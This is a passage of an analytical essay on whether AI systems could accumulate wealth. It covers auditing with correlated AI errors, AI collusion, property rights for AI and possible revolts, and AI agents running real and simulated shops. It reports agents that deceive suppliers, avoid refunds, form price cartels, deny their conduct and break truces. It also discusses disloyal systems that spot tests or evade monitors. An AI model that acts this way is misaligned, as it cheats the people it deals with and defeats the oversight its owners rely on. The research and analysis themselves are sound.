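The last row matters most because an auditor that shares the manager's goals may overlook every theft that serves them, however skilled the auditor is. If there is a 20 per cent chance that all three auditors share the manager's goals and would cover for it, and they are otherwise honest and independent, the chance of a missed theft is about 20.1 per cent. Hiring a hundred more auditors of the same kind would reduce that only to 20 per cent.

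One human auditor can help more than many copies of the same AI auditor. If she misses 30 per cent of thefts, for reasons unrelated to the AI auditors' failures, adding her to the three identical AI auditors cuts the chance of a missed theft from 10 per cent to 3 per cent.

To recover stolen money, somebody has to detect the theft, prove it, order the money returned and move it. Any one of several auditors can detect a theft, but recovery fails if any of these four steps fails. Suppose an AI system handles each step and each has a 20 per cent chance of being disloyal. If the four are independent, the chance that all are loyal is only 41 per cent. If they are copies of one system, it is 80 per cent, but this advantage disappears if the AI system managing the money is also a copy. The enforcers are then disloyal in exactly the cases where the manager steals, and the firm recovers nothing. A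 firm should at least avoid using the same AI system to manage its money and to police the manager.

The regress also stops wherever people can check a result themselves. An AI auditor that reports a false invoice can point to the bank record, and a clerk can confirm it in an hour, even if she could never have found the invoice among 100,000 others. She can't check in the same way whether the auditor left out other false invoices. The firm could plant fifty fake thefts in its books and count how many the auditor reports. This works as long as the auditor can't tell the fake thefts from real ones, because a disloyal auditor that can will report all fifty and leave out the real ones.

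### How alike AI systems are

Using AI systems from different developers should make their failures more independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much by asking nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and Kohli used a standard formula to turn this into an effective number of independent judges:

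n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n is about 2.2. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth about 2.5, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as its best single member, when independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94 per cent. Differences in how hard the questions were explained little of the gap.

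Other studies also found that models share mistakes, though their estimates of how many differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten openly available models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and found that differences in developer, in the wording of instructions or in the random start of training didn't explain the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from three developers on 568 yes-or-no questions about world events, and found that their forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from the method, however. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error each time.

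Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those made by different companies.

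Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others' answers. A marker accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it scored weaker models too highly, especially those from its own developer. Similarly, an AI auditor is likely to approve an AI manager's payment of an inflated invoice if it would have paid the invoice itself.

These studies measured honest mistakes, mostly on questions about language or general knowledge, so the correlations could be quite different for auditing. The averages may also understate the danger, because a disloyal manager can choose what to steal and how. In Kohli's test, it would choose something like the 51 pairs that fooled all nine judges, where the chance of detection was zero. A manager that is a copy of its auditor might find those blind spots by noticing what it would overlook itself.

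### Whether AI systems would cover for each other

An auditor with goals of its own has no reason to protect the manager, but the manager could bribe it. Suppose the firm gives an AI auditor 10 dollars' worth of computing time for exposing a theft, and the manager can secretly give it 1 dollar's worth a month for staying quiet. If the firm replaces auditors after 20 months on average, the auditor can expect about 20 dollars' worth for staying quiet, so it does. If the firm replaces them after 5 months, the auditor can expect only about 5 dollars' worth and does better by reporting the theft. Frequent replacement doesn't help if the auditor shares the manager's goals, because it will stay quiet without a bribe, and so will a replacement that is another copy of it.

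Experiments suggest that AI systems can learn to cooperate against others without agreeing to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits, but nobody told them how customers would respond. Two agents instructed to care about long-run profit settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which each seller keeps its price high because it expects a price cut to start a price war.

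The collusion was weaker when the agents differed in certain ways, as the next table shows.

| Sellers' agents | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger patient model and a smaller one | 21% |

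This may be somewhat reassuring, because real markets have many sellers with different aims and information. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one made hardly any difference. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. A firm that used a small, cheap model to audit a large one might therefore get less protection from the difference in size than it expects.

The agents in this experiment were also doing what their principals wanted, since they raised the sellers' profits at the customers' expense. The results show that AI agents can coordinate without talking, but not that they would coordinate against their owners. An AI manager and an AI auditor that coordinated against their owner would have to give up whatever the owner offers for honesty.

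Catching collusion may be harder than preventing it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) lists experiments in which AI agents colluded on prices, in auctions and by dividing up markets. It cites one by Lee and Park which found that monitoring the agents' written reasoning misses collusion. Such reasoning can still be useful, since Keppo and colleagues' agents wrote openly about avoiding price wars. But a disloyal auditor would have a reason to hide collusion, which those agents did not.

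A penalty's effect also depends on whether it grows with the offence. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a cartel risks detection each year. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price that the cartel eventually charges, but a fixed fine doesn't change it. Switching off a disloyal AI system resembles a fixed fine. If the system would be switched off for stealing 1,000 dollars, the threat gives it no reason to stop there, unless stealing more makes detection more likely.

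### Holding AI systems to contracts

Carlier and Davidson thought it implausible that people could enforce contracts with AI systems that quickly became too powerful for human institutions. They thought enforcement plausible if the systems were about as clever as people, or if people used powerful AI systems as enforcers. Using AI enforcers raises the same problem again, because they too would need to be loyal or have some other reason to side with people.

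Carlier and Davidson also argued that if people couldn't hold AI systems to contracts, they would promptly realise this and stop using the systems, so we should expect contracts to be enforceable wherever people use AI. This argument seems to avoid the regress. A commenter found the claim plausible but debatable, and objected that it seems to assume part of what is in dispute.

The objection is right, because people have to notice a breach before they can respond to it. The firm with the disloyal fund manager saw only a slightly weak year. A firm might also notice the breach and keep using the AI system. If the best human manager would earn the firm 4 per cent and the disloyal AI system earns it 5, the firm makes more money by keeping the AI system. Thousands of firms could each sensibly make this choice, and together they would let AI systems accumulate more and more money. The argument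 works better for large, obvious breaches. A firm whose AI system emptied its bank account would stop using it, though the firm might be unable to recover the money by then.

Another commenter considered legal contracts irrelevant and expected them to be unenforceable in the really bad cases they would be meant to prevent. He argued that people will instead delegate to AI systems by shaping what the systems want, and that a system will keep this kind of contract because it wants to. Delegation may work this way, but a system that wants what its principal intended is loyal, so the economic boundedness argument would still depend on loyalty.

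Some contracts hold without a court. A baker and a miller who trade every week have a reason to deal honestly, because each would lose the other's future business by cheating. Carlier and Davidson doubted that the prospect of losing business would restrain an AI system too powerful for the police to control. Such a system could copy itself to do the work people had been doing for it, or force them to keep doing it.

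Institutions can improve, but it takes time. A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested studying how societies developed the institutions that keep human agents honest, but worried that people might not have as much time with AI. Auditing rules often follow scandals, and they work because new bookkeepers are much like the ones before them.

### What buyers can select for

Customers can drop a disloyal AI system without going to court. This could favour loyalty or only good behaviour under observation, depending on whether the systems can tell when a customer is watching.

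Suppose a disloyal system cheats on one job in a hundred, and a buyer thoroughly checks 300 jobs at random. If the system can't tell which jobs will be checked, the buyer has a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. A system that understood this would have to cheat much less often, or stop, to avoid being caught. But if the system can recognise the checks, it will pass all 300 and go on cheating elsewhere. If buyers repeatedly chose systems that passed such checks, they would favour those that are good at spotting a test.

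Buyers who judge only by results will be slow to detect disloyalty. The disloyal fund manager earned 5 per cent a year when a loyal one would have earned 6. If luck typically moves the fund's annual return up or down by 10 points, the firm would need about 400 years of results before the one-point shortfall was twice the typical effect of luck on the average return, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

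Buyers could detect disloyalty more easily if many firms used copies of the same system. A developer that sold a system to 400 firms would have 400 years of results after one year. Because markets tend to rise and fall together, those results would be less informative than 400 independent years, but someone could still learn far more from them than from one client's results. That person would have to be honest, collect and analyse the results, and know what a loyal system would have earned.

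The same difficulty came up in AXRP's *48* (2026), Daniel Filan's podcast interview with Guive Assadi, the chief of staff of a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Assadi thought it would be pretty easy to train an AI system to hand its wages to its developer. Filan expected this to get harder once systems could pursue a plan for months. Assadi asked him to predict when it would become hard, and Filan declined, partly because a system might be "playing the long game". Assadi replied that surely some observation should settle the matter. An observation would be useful to a customer only if a patient, disloyal system couldn't easily fake it, such as how the system behaved when it was sure that nobody would ever find out.

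### Letting AI systems own property

Some writers would rather give disloyal AI systems a reason to uphold the law than rely on others to enforce it. Their opponents doubt that property law could matter to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that such systems would destroy humanity, compared a human legal claim to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on a card and waving it at the sea.

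The comparison with the sea works for a single AI system that is stronger than everyone who might enforce the law. It is less convincing if many systems have to deal with one another because, unlike anything in the sea, they might want rules about who owns what and object to a theft.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts people and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. People can switch an AI system off or retrain it, which gives it a reason to strike first, and people who expect this have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The two sides could then make many small trades, and an attacker would lose all future trades.

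Their argument doesn't assume loyalty. In AXRP's *44* (2025), an earlier episode of the same podcast, Salib said they have in mind systems whose own goals are somewhat misaligned with human goals but not completely opposed to them.

Matthew Barnett, who has written in favour of trade with AI systems, distinguishes two meanings of "aligned". An AI system might do what someone wants because it shares that person's values, or because the person has offered it a good deal. A system that cared only about paperclips could work for a wage and spend it on paperclips. It would not be loyal, since it would serve its employer only while the deal was worth keeping, but both sides would gain in the meantime. Barnett thinks deals are much easier to arrange than shared values, because even slightly wrong values can lead to terrible results when a powerful system pursues them. A reader suggested that some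 shared values would still be necessary, such as an unwillingness to kill people if a power struggle broke out.

Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to want human labour, but Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, allows for a future in which people do no useful work and live on what they own. He argues that AI systems would still respect human property because taking it would make every other owner afraid of being next. He gives the example of Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all, and they could easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent when the Bolsheviks seized land and factories after 1917.

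A short calculation, again only an illustration, shows how a stake in the law could keep the peace and what it would cost. Suppose AI systems acting together own a share w of all wealth. They could try to seize the rest, with a chance p of success. The attempt would destroy a share c of all wealth, and if it failed they would lose everything they had. On average, they do better by keeping the peace if

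w ≥ p(1 − c)

In this model, AI systems that own nothing always gain by attempting a revolt. If a revolt would destroy nothing, systems with a 30 per cent chance of success must own 30 per cent of all wealth before peace is the better choice for them, and systems with a 90 per cent chance must own 90 per cent. The share they must own therefore rises as they grow stronger. If a revolt would destroy 80 per cent of all wealth, roughly as bad as the collapse of Russian industry, owning 18 per cent would be enough even with a 90 per cent chance of success. Assadi's argument amounts to a claim that a revolt would destroy a large share of wealth.

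Filan doubted that people's property would be safe from AI systems. Seizing property usually wrecks an economy because it frightens productive people, but if humans no longer produced anything, AI systems could take their property and promise to leave every productive owner alone. Assadi answered that AI systems will also become obsolete as better ones replace them, so none of them should want a rule that lets others rob the unproductive. He also suggested that weaker systems might refuse to work for stronger ones that had broken the rules. Filan replied that a stronger system could get rid of the weaker ones and run more copies of itself on their computers.

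Assadi admits his plan fails if one system quickly surpasses everyone else, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules among themselves. He puts the chance of a sudden burst of self-improvement at 5 to 10 per cent. He also thinks near-perfect coordination is unlikely, because even perfectly rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to make binding promises. Copies of one system might find it easier to share information and make such promises.

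Even a general respect for property could break down after one violation. Filan imagined many AI systems, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one does so is about 39 per cent, and after that the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi conceded that this was somewhat concerning. He suggested that AI systems might police one another to protect the whole arrangement. Human owners would then again depend on AI enforcers, though this time on the enforcers' self-interest. He put the risk of human extinction, slavery or something similar at 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

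Mowshowitz expects less restraint. He agrees that AI systems would find it hard to do business without property rights. But if people weren't losing their wealth to the systems fast enough, he would expect the systems at some point to seize it together, while still respecting one another's property. He notes that groups that were rich but otherwise powerless have often had their wealth seized this way.

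Assadi replies that he sees no reason why the world should divide into AI systems and people, since alliances that mixed the two would be just as natural. He thinks that denying AI systems any rights would encourage the division, and cites slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. Neither Alaska nor the slave revolts match the case of AI closely, because Alaskans vote, work and resemble the people who might rob them, and rebellious slaves had masters no cleverer than themselves. But Mowshowitz's examples fit idle human owners better than Alaska does, because such owners would have much worth taking and little power to defend it.

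Whoever is right about peace, granting these rights means giving up the legal limit on AI wealth. In an online discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Another point in the reply was cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift from things that machines make cheaply towards services that still need people. This shift might keep people in work, but it wouldn't keep them rich relative to AI systems if, as Restrepo found, nearly all income eventually goes to computing power.

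Assadi told Filan that AI systems will control most property "kind of regardless of what we do". He expects them to earn higher wages than people and invest the money. People would keep what they own now and live on the income, so they could be safe and very rich even as their share of wealth fell towards zero.

Giving AI systems rights might reduce hidden diversion. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AI systems with rights would have less reason to deceive people, and a system that could earn computing time openly might not steal it. But owners could no longer recover any of the system's savings, because those would legally belong to it.

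Assadi's forecast is also hard to reconcile with one of the main reasons for expecting AI systems to stay poor. If competition among copies keeps their pay close to their running cost, AI systems could have full property rights and still save almost nothing. They would then have little to lose in a revolt, and their property rights would give them hardly any reason to protect anyone else's.

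## Whether loyal AI would keep wealth in human hands

If the economic argument that AI wealth will stay limited only restated the assumption that AI is aligned, loyal AI would be enough for its conclusion to hold. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues that people could lose most of their share of wealth even if they start out owning everything and the change is slow and peaceful. Parts of his argument depend on disloyal AI, but others require only independent AI systems, which keep what they earn and are neither loyal nor disloyal because they have no principal to betray.

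### Five ways for owners to fall behind

Millidge compares humanity to the landowning aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. When industrialization began, aristocrats owned most of the capital, and factories, canals and railways needed a lot of it, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to profit. But within 100 to 200 years, they were minor players at best.

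One reason he gives is that the form of capital changed. Farmland earned a predictable return, while factories were riskier but earned more and, unlike land, could multiply. Industrialists who started with far less wealth overtook the landowners. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, so people who own most capital now won't necessarily own most of it later.

The natural defence is to own a little of everything. Trammell and Patel and an essay from the blog No Set Gauge all predict that AI systems will give everyone about equally good investment advice. According to Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the essay concludes that each person's share of wealth would stay the same. Millidge doubts that anyone can invest in the whole economy. Index funds hold established companies, but in an economic revolution most of the growth goes to new ones. These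 often expand by reinvesting their profits instead of selling shares, so even a perfectly loyal AI adviser may be unable to invest in them.

His third reason is that owners can't charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Suppose the owner of a data centre rents out computing time to three independent AI systems, which could make 10, 7 and 4 dollars from an hour. If the owner has to set a single price, 7 dollars brings in the most. Two systems pay it, and the one that makes 10 dollars keeps 3, which it can save and invest. To take those 3 dollars, the owner would have to know what the hour was worth to each system. Feudal landlords came close to charging tenants the most they would pay, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield, but landlords had much less idea what a factory on the same field would earn.

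Competition among copies could close this leak even if the systems weren't loyal. If anyone could run a copy of the system that makes 10 dollars an hour, the copies would bid against each other until the price was close to 10. Value leaks only to a system with something its rivals lack, such as private knowledge of where to build.

The fourth reason is that small losses compound. If incumbents lose 1 per cent of value to newcomers in each economic generation, and the newcomers keep it, the incumbents' share halves in about 69 generations. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. If they lost 50 per cent per generation, they would have less than 1 per cent left after seven. But he assumes that value never flows back to the incumbents. As with the recovery of diverted wealth, a steady flow back would stop their share from falling towards zero.

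Managers know more about a business than its investors do and care more about it, so investors have little control in practice. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster and coordinate better than their investors.

All five could make a particular owner poorer, but people as a group lose wealth only if someone other than a person gains it.

| Reason | If every AI system works loyally for a person | What it takes for people as a group to lose |
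|---|---|---|
| New forms of capital | Different people get rich | Independent AI systems that own the new capital |
| Nobody can invest in everything | Some people miss the growth and others get it | Independent AI systems that own the new companies |
| Value leaks to the better informed | It leaks to other people | Independent AI systems with private knowledge |
| Small leaks compound | The human total stays the same | Any leak to a holder that is not a person |
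| Managers know more than investors | Managers pass on what they earn | Disloyal AI |

Only the last reason depends on AI being disloyal. The others depend on AI systems being independent and able to hold wealth, which current law prevents them from doing in their own names.

Millidge proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, while continuing to use AI agents that strictly follow human instructions. He sees little direct economic incentive to build independent systems, though he expects some to appear through mistakes, hostile people or a slow drift towards autonomy. A commenter on his essay thought the incentives were stronger, because an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't. That gives owners a reason to build agents capable of pursuing long-term goals, but they still gain nothing by letting those agents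 keep the profits.

### What happened to the aristocrats

Other commenters disputed the history. One wrote that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and mentioned the French royals and the Qing dynasty.

A third commenter objected to measuring the old landowning class by today's British nobility, which has about 1,500 members. The commenter estimated that at least 1 per cent of Europeans lived off land in the 18th century. If even 0.1 per cent still did, that would be about 68,000 people in the United Kingdom and more than 700,000 in Europe. The commenter doubted that most of the 1,500 nobles could live on land rents, let alone so many others. Another replied that 7 per cent of American tax returns report rental income, and guessed that more than 1 per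 cent of Americans could easily live on land rents. But few American landlords inherited their buildings from aristocrats.

The two sides were measuring different things, absolute wealth and share of total wealth. Suppose a family has a million dollars in a country worth a billion. If the family's fortune grows to 50 million while the country's wealth grows to a trillion, the heirs are very rich, but their share has fallen from 0.1 per cent to 0.005 per cent. Millidge's claim is about shares, and he grants that many aristocrats' descendants probably live better than their ancestors did.

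Economic historians also disagree with him about the causes. *Social class and the spirit of capitalism* treats the decline of the British aristocracy as a puzzle, because standard theories of wealth inequality can't explain why people with more money and education failed to lead industrialisation. It discusses a model in which people's preferences develop with their circumstances. If the aristocrats' preferences held them back, good advice might not have saved them. Allen (2009), an economist, argues that English aristocrats only looked inefficient, and that they were selling their services as trustworthy servants and putting their wealth into "hostage capital", presumably assets they stood to lose if they broke that trust. By his account, they grew exceedingly wealthy until about 1880, roughly a century after British industrialisation began.

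Whatever the cause, the aristocrats lost ground to other people. Owners of loyal AI would in effect have industrialists who wanted only to make them richer, which the aristocrats did not have.

### Copying a rival's strategy

One commenter based a reply to Millidge on that difference. If aristocrats had owned some percentage of all capital, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had been fully devoted to enriching them, the aristocrats would have had no principal-agent problem, and their side would have known everything their rivals knew. The commenter accepted Millidge's analysis if nobody finds a competitive solution to alignment, meaning a way to make AI loyal without making it worse at its job. If someone does find one, the commenter thought, people would probably keep most of the capital even if independent AI remained legal, as long as there was no violence.

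Christiano (2019) had already examined the general idea behind this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99, and draws on an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. If people split into 99 groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, so people would keep 99 per cent.

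The symmetry holds only if people can copy what the AI does. Christiano therefore assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. That influence must also be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it. The assumption is most plausible for making money. If an unaligned system gets rich by buying copper mines, an aligned system with the same ability and budget can buy them too and keep the profits for people. A majority can copy a minority in this way, though the reverse isn't always possible.

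Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to reason with, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The first, which he considers the most important, is that people may be able to build clever AI but not aligned AI. Building a very clever AI would then serve the AI's goals without helping ours. The assumption therefore depends on AI being loyal and can't be used as a substitute for loyalty.

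Several of the other failures Christiano describes could happen even if people's own AI systems were perfectly loyal. A group with 1 per cent of resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half, and the majority couldn't copy that threat. This is why the commenter had to rule out violence. Unaligned systems with simple, explicit goals might also find it easier to pool their wealth than 99 groups of people with vaguer goals. Christiano thinks lotteries, agreed divisions of the proceeds and similar arrangements would let people coordinate well enough.

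Wei Dai argued that an AI system that defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, and so will do worse than a rival that pursues its own goals. For example, a user who can't follow a subtle investment strategy might forbid it. Christiano answered that he meant broader instructions, such as making money while ensuring that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. This answer covers owners who delegate sensibly, but Christiano also worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Loyalty might not prevent this, because a loyal system might warn its owner against the transfer and still carry it out.

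The failure that matters most for ownership concerns saving. If an AI system with 1 per cent of resources puts everything towards the future and people put in only a tenth of what they have, Christiano calculates that the system could end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. He calls this a one-time advantage, which is right if people set aside a fixed part of their wealth, never touch it and spend the rest, but too optimistic if they keep spending out of everything they own. The AI system's share would then grow every year, like that of Trammell's saver who always wants more capital. Christiano suggests that the majority could claw back the advantage by taxing savers.

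### A foundation with no owner

In these cases, wealth moves to AI systems that people didn't choose to serve. Kulveit, whose essay on post-AGI economics criticised models that leave their assumptions unstated, described a case without such systems. A reader had suggested that Trammell and Patel needed only to state that they were assuming a great solution to alignment and the survival of current institutions. Kulveit replied that this doesn't specify whom or what the AI systems are aligned to. He thought many of the problems would go away if all AI systems together served the good of humanity. If they were aligned only in a narrower sense, people could own almost none of the world's capital even if every AI system did its duty.

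He imagined a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science. AI systems govern the foundation because people would protect its mission less reliably. The foundation keeps its discoveries as intellectual property and reinvests the income. The philanthropist may later change his mind, but by then no person receives the income or influences how the foundation uses it.

In a hypothetical example, the philanthropist gives the foundation 1 billion dollars, and everyone else has 99 billion. All wealth earns 5 per cent a year. The foundation's patents pay for its research, so it can reinvest the full return, while people spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year.

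| Years after the gift | Foundation's share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 230 | 50% |
| 400 | 97% |

After 230 years, people would have roughly 98 trillion dollars, about a thousand times what they had at the start, but the foundation would have as much. Its accounts would be accurate, every payment would follow the contracts, and no money would have been stolen.

The foundation's AI systems would still be poor in the economic boundedness argument's sense, because they control the money for the philanthropist's purpose and not for their own. The argument's conclusion could therefore be true even if people owned very little. The zero for loyal AI in the earlier probability calculation could still be correct, since it covered only wealth that AI systems hold for their own ends.

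Whether these systems are loyal depends on who their principal is. A system loyal to the living philanthropist would try to return the money when he asked for it, but one loyal to the foundation would refuse, as human trustees sometimes have to when a donor has regrets. Once he dies, only the foundation is left, and loyalty to it keeps the money away from everyone else.

In a separate debate with Kulveit, one participant doubted that people would hand over organisations in this way. The participant argued that shareholders and directors want to keep their power, so they wouldn't have an AI system serve a mission instead of them, especially if honest AI advisers warned them what would follow. For the same reason, it wouldn't matter much if AI systems made all the business decisions, as long as people got to spend the profits. This argument works well for companies with living shareholders,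 but less well for a philanthropist, who means to give the money away. One large gift could be enough, since the foundation never spends its capital.

Christiano considered a similar danger from organisations that pursue their own agendas, and thought it less serious than misaligned AI. He reasoned that most of a company's influence goes to people, through wages for employees and dividends for shareholders. Kulveit's foundation has no employees or shareholders, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

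Competition might push ordinary companies in the same direction. Another participant in the debate with Kulveit imagined two rival teams of people and AI systems. One team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that the people must stay in charge. The participant expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. The outcome depends on how much the condition slows the second team. A company whose shareholders have the right to withdraw money could grow as fast as one without that arrangement, as long as they don't use the right. If they regularly withdrew money to live on, the company would grow more slowly.

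### What has to be added to loyalty

Suppose people's wealth earns a return of *r*ₕ a year and they spend a share *s*ₕ of it, while all other holders earn *r*ₒ and spend *s*ₒ. If no wealth passes between the two groups, the human share doesn't fall as long as

*r*ₕ − *s*ₕ ≥ *r*ₒ − *s*ₒ

Loyalty stops AI agents from moving wealth from the first group to the second, but it doesn't determine any of these four numbers. A competitive solution to alignment would make the two returns about equal, because loyal systems could then invest as well as any others. Without such a solution, people's share of wealth would shrink faster. If loyal systems earned one percentage point less than the foundation, the foundation would own half of all wealth after about 150 years instead of 230.

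Even with equal returns, people would still save less than the other holders of wealth. They could save as much as those holders do, or ensure that there are no other significant holders. The second option means keeping independent AI systems from owning property and giving every AI-run foundation or company an owner who can claim its income. Both options work only if nobody takes wealth by force.

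Loyalty alone is therefore not enough to keep wealth in human hands. If every AI system is loyal to some principal, AI systems will stay poor in their own right, but this follows almost from the definition of loyalty and depends little on economics. The claim that people will keep the wealth also assumes that the owners are people and that they save enough to remain owners.

Ordinary law is part of what is missing. If the law required the philanthropist's foundation to pay out 2 per cent of its wealth to people each year, the same percentage of their own wealth that people spend, the foundation's share of total wealth would never rise above its initial 1 per cent.

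## What AI agents have done with their principals' money and instructions

The disloyal fund manager is hypothetical, but companies have let AI agents run real shops since 2025, and some agents have misused real computers. Each case's relevance to AI wealth depends on who gained, whether the agent disobeyed its principal, and whether it wronged anyone else. An agent that cheats customers to enrich its owner is dangerous, but it doesn't increase the wealth that AI systems control for their own ends.

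In an early study in 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson had language models do a simple online shopping task for a user and found that the models overrode the user's objectives. Later trials have lasted longer, and some have involved real money.

### A shop that was too generous

In a joint project with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's account of the project's first phase, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

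Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which it did better. Newer models replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

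Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the manager refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. In one message to Claudius, it put the shop $12,287.25 short of its revenue target, although the gap was $12,350.80 according to the figures in the same message.

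Anthropic noted that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which made sense because both ran on the same underlying model. The fault they shared here was generosity, but a firm that hired identical AI auditors would face the same problem of shared blind spots.

The money Claudius lost went to its customers. Its owners earned less than they could have, but Claudius collected no agency rent because it kept nothing for itself. Anthropic suspects that the models did business like a friend who wants to be nice because they were trained to be helpful. Their other mistakes were similarly naive. They agreed to fix the price of onions months ahead, which American law has banned since 1958, and dropped the plan when a staff member told them it was illegal. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage, then backed down when someone pointed out that it had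 no authority to employ people.

Such generosity could still add to AI wealth if the customer were another AI system. A disloyal system might persuade a gullible one to sell it computing time at a loss, and the seller's owner would see only that the sale lost money.

Claudius also lacked the power that the fund manager abused. It could look for suppliers but couldn't pay them, because Anthropic wanted a person to check each purchase. The sums in such trials are small too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of more than $14,000. An agent that diverted 2 per cent of an average machine's sales would have taken about $40.

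### Cheating on the owner's behalf

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine business for a year. It must handle daily fees, delays and suppliers who try to take advantage of it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent's score is its final bank balance, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

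The news site Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87, about 22 times what it started with.

Opus 4.6 made some of its money by cheating. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it told one supplier that it bought only from them, while also ordering from competitors, and got a 40 per cent price cut. It also avoided paying refunds to customers who complained about quality. At the end of the year it listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies and noted that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

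In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there. According to the website AI in Arabia, it also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and months later denied doing so.

Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models but also performed worse. The company found none of the earlier models' deception in Opus 4.8. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model it wrote about, Claude Fable 5, fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Andon Labs also suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it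 dealt with other agents much more.

Fable 5 planned to make one competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, which would have given it control over part of a business it didn't own.

Three models from different companies competed in the Arena in July 2026. The next table shows each model's final balance, from TechFeed, and the number of truces it broke, from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

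| Agent | Final balance, in dollars | Truces broken across all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | About 7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | About 7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | About 3,200 | 1 |

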